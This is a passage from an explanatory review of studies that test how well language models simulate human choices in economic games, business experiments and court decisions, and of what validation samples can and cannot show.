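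The general personas came from three existing collections, including summaries of survey answers and backstories from an election study. In the public goods game, two of the three collections scored slightly lower than using no profile. The personas describe different people from the players, so the comparison can't show whether they failed because they contained the wrong kind of information or because they described the wrong population.

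The earlier experiments predicted fairly well which features would be useful in the later ones. Na and colleagues ranked the features in each set of experiments by how much they reduced the error. The rank correlation between the two sets, where 1 means identical order, was 0.884 in public goods, 0.768 in bargaining and 0.893 in money requests. Some features made predictions worse. A tendency to make promises ranked last in public goods both times, as did readiness to accept profitable offers in bargaining. But growing eagerness to trade near the end of a bargaining game helped only in the earlier experiments.

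One feature may be enough only because the rules changed. Na and colleagues also split the bargaining data so that both halves included games with two, three and four types of chip, which mostly tested predictions about new people. In that test, the profile with all features scored 81.0, compared with 67.8 for the single feature chosen from one half of the data. When the number of chip types was new, the full profile scored only 53.1. Perhaps much of the extra detail described how people behave with two or three types of chip and didn't help with four. This reading is tentative because the two tests used different games and the smaller test had only 18.

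The results also depend on the model. The simulator was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. When the larger GPT-5.1 played the bargaining games, it scored 91.6 without a profile and 95.2 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. In public goods games it scored −9.3 without a profile and 58.6 with one, so using a larger model didn't always remove the need for profiles. The best features also changed with the model, so anyone who switches models would have to select them again.

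### A good crowd and the wrong response

The scores for money requests can miss errors because Na and colleagues pooled all the designs that shared a type of bonus rule before comparing simulated and human requests. If people ask for low amounts under one payoff design and high amounts under another, a simulation that swaps the two would still match the pooled requests perfectly.

When the researchers compared requests separately for each payoff design, the simulations without a profile were closer to the human choices. Their average distance was 0.271, compared with 0.319 for simulations with the best single feature and 0.320 for those with all seven. The earlier experiments did not reveal this because the researchers had also used the pooled measure to choose the features.

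The separate comparison is also flawed because it sets one simulated request against several human ones, which puts a realistically varied simulation at a disadvantage. If people's requests are spread evenly over the permitted range, a request drawn at random from the same spread will differ from theirs by a third of the range on average. A simulator that always outputs the middle amount will differ by only a quarter. This may explain some of the advantage of using no profile. Still, a city that wants to know the effect of a higher fare needs to predict how people will respond to that particular fare, and the pooled score doesn't show whether a simulation gets this right.

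Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, studied how simulated people respond when conditions change by giving 11 language models the instructions from nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The best models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of the results in seven of the nine experiments, but the spread of individual decisions often differed from the spread among real people.

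Predictions could be far off in size even when their direction was right. In one experiment, people forecast demand from past sales, and the researchers estimated how much they adjusted to their latest error, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The best adjustment is 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People adjusted by 0.59 and 0.89, so they overreacted strongly in the stable market and underreacted slightly in the unstable one. GPT-4 adjusted by 0.16 and 0.33. It passes the test because it errs in the same directions, but a manager who relied on it would expect people to overreact mildly in stable markets and underreact severely in unstable ones.

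Experiments in which people have to interpret each other's behavior were harder to reproduce. In one, customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase makes the wait longer for the next customer. If some customers know how good the product is, a long wait is a good sign and a short one is a bad sign, like an empty restaurant. When informed customers might be present, the uninformed customers simulated by GPT-4 bought at the shortest wait only 11.7% of the time, down from 100%, but they didn't treat longer waits as a good sign. Those simulated by DeepSeek did, with purchases at a three-week wait rising from 0.7% to 89.1%, but they still bought at the shortest wait almost every time. No model reproduced both of these human responses.

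Zhang and colleagues credit instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches models to follow requests, for much of the models' success. But all 11 models had gone through it, so the study had no untuned models for comparison. Binz and colleagues compared models with and without instruction tuning on a much larger set of experiments and found the opposite.

Another approach is to give the model a formula for human error. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had language models play a court that hears evidence and updates its belief in a defendant's guilt. One of their formulas is

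belief in guilt ∝ (chance of the evidence if guilty)^β × (earlier belief in guilt)^α

with a matching expression for innocence. If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose the court starts at 50% and hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. With β = 1 its belief rises to 80%. A court that underreacts, with β = 0.5, reaches 67%, and one that overreacts, with β = 2, reaches 94%.

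Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to follow several such formulas. Training reduced the models' errors by 17% to 36% when α, β and similar settings were outside most of the range used in training. In a separate test, training on the formula above reduced errors on different formulas by 6% to 28%, and the models did worst on the formula least like the one they had learned. These tests measure how well a model follows a formula rather than how well it predicts people. To compare with real decisions, the researchers fitted the formula to historical verdicts from London's Old Bailey court. For stronger models, the fitted formula matched the verdicts about 5% to 9% better than a persona did. The researchers estimated the settings for each court session from that session's own verdicts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a new court.

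### A new kind of task

Na and colleagues also used profiles from one family of games to simulate another. The best money-request profile scored −68.0 on public goods games. The groups simulated with it differed from human groups in efficiency by about 0.37, compared with 0.26 for the uninformed guess and about the same for no profile. Adding a second feature raised the score only to −43.4.

The other transfers had mixed results. Profiles from public goods and bargaining improved the simulation of money requests, at least on the pooled measure. Bargaining profiles raised the score for public goods, but not by enough to rule out chance. No profile from another family clearly helped or hurt the simulation of bargaining. In every case, the profile from the game's own family did best.

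Na and colleagues suggest that a single money request may reveal too little about a person, whereas a long game with other people shows habits that carry over. The feature used to describe the person, close attention to payoffs, may also be part of the reason. In a money-request game, someone who pays close attention to payoffs makes a sensible request. In a public-goods game, the same description could lead the simulator to keep its money, because a player who cares only about their own payoff often does best by contributing nothing. But real people who pay attention to payoffs may still cooperate.

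No one could have predicted this failure from the money-request data. Sensitivity to payoffs was the best feature in both the earlier and later money-request experiments. That ranking covers only money requests, and it would take human results from public-goods games to show that the feature makes predictions worse there.

Jo similarly found that how well a fine-tuned model did on a new survey topic depended on how closely people's views on it were related to their views on the topic used for fine-tuning, as views on politics are related to trust in institutions. Outside surveys, fine-tuning had side effects that were hard to foresee. For example, a model that Jo fine-tuned on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

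The strongest evidence of broad transfer comes from Centaur, a language model that Binz and others fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues later tested it on tasks from their newer collection that had played no part in its training. It predicted people better than before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), so the real average gain is probably between 0.08 and 0.48. This is good evidence that training on many kinds of task helps with others, and that post-training doesn't have to make a model less like people. But Centaur may still have become worse at some tasks, and the result falls well short of establishing the earlier claim that it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

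### What a validation sample can support

Hullman and colleagues use Centaur as an example of a common pattern in which researchers show that a model matches people on some tasks, then treat it as a substitute for people on others. Some have proposed using models this way to study people from the past or to simulate experiments that would be unethical to run, where no human answers will ever be available. Hullman and colleagues give several reasons why a good match on the first set of tasks doesn't justify substituting the model for people on the others.

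Language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, so a model that reproduces a famous experiment may be recalling the published finding. The match is then weak evidence that the model can predict an experiment nobody has run. In a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only Hewitt's had tested models on new scenarios against human forecasts of the same results. Na and colleagues reduced the risk of memorization by using experiments that became public in August and September 2025, months after their models' training data ended. Zhang and colleagues used well-known experiments, so memorization could explain some of the models' successes, though not their failures.

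People also expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's would. Someone who can define "metaphor" can usually recognize one in a poem, so a teacher only needs to test the definition. A language model may define the word correctly and still fail to recognize a metaphor. The customers in the queueing experiment are another example of this kind of gap, since a person who sees why a long queue is good news would probably also see why an empty shop is bad news. A few well-chosen questions can therefore show that a person understands something, but may show much less about a model.

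Like random checks after deployment, a validation sample supports a claim about a whole set of situations if researchers define that set in advance and choose from it at random. They could, for instance, draw from a list of every combination of group size, budget and number of rounds in a game. The resulting estimate of the model's accuracy is fair even if the model has memorized some of the games, because the sample contains memorized games in about the same proportion as the list. But the estimate applies only to games on the list. If the list contains only money-request games, testing more of them won't show how well the model predicts behavior in public-goods games.

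Even accurate predictions can give a wrong answer to the question a researcher cares about. Suppose supporters of two parties both give $50 to charity on average, and a model predicts $52 for one party and $48 for the other. If the parties are the same size, the model's errors average to zero, but a researcher who relies on it will report a $4 gap that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

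Some researchers prefer to combine simulated answers with some real ones. Suppose a city simulates 10,000 residents and finds that 60% support a new tram line. It then asks 200 real residents, chosen at random, and 50% are in favor, while the model had predicted 58% for the same people. The model overestimated their support by 8 points, so the city subtracts 8 points from the original 60% and gets a corrected estimate of 52%. This estimate is more precise when the simulation captures real differences between people well. A poor simulation makes it less precise but doesn't bias it.

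The correction works only if the real answers are to the same question as the predicted ones. The city can survey 200 people about trams in a few days, but to correct a forecast of how many people would ride at double the fare, it would have to charge that fare on some of its routes.
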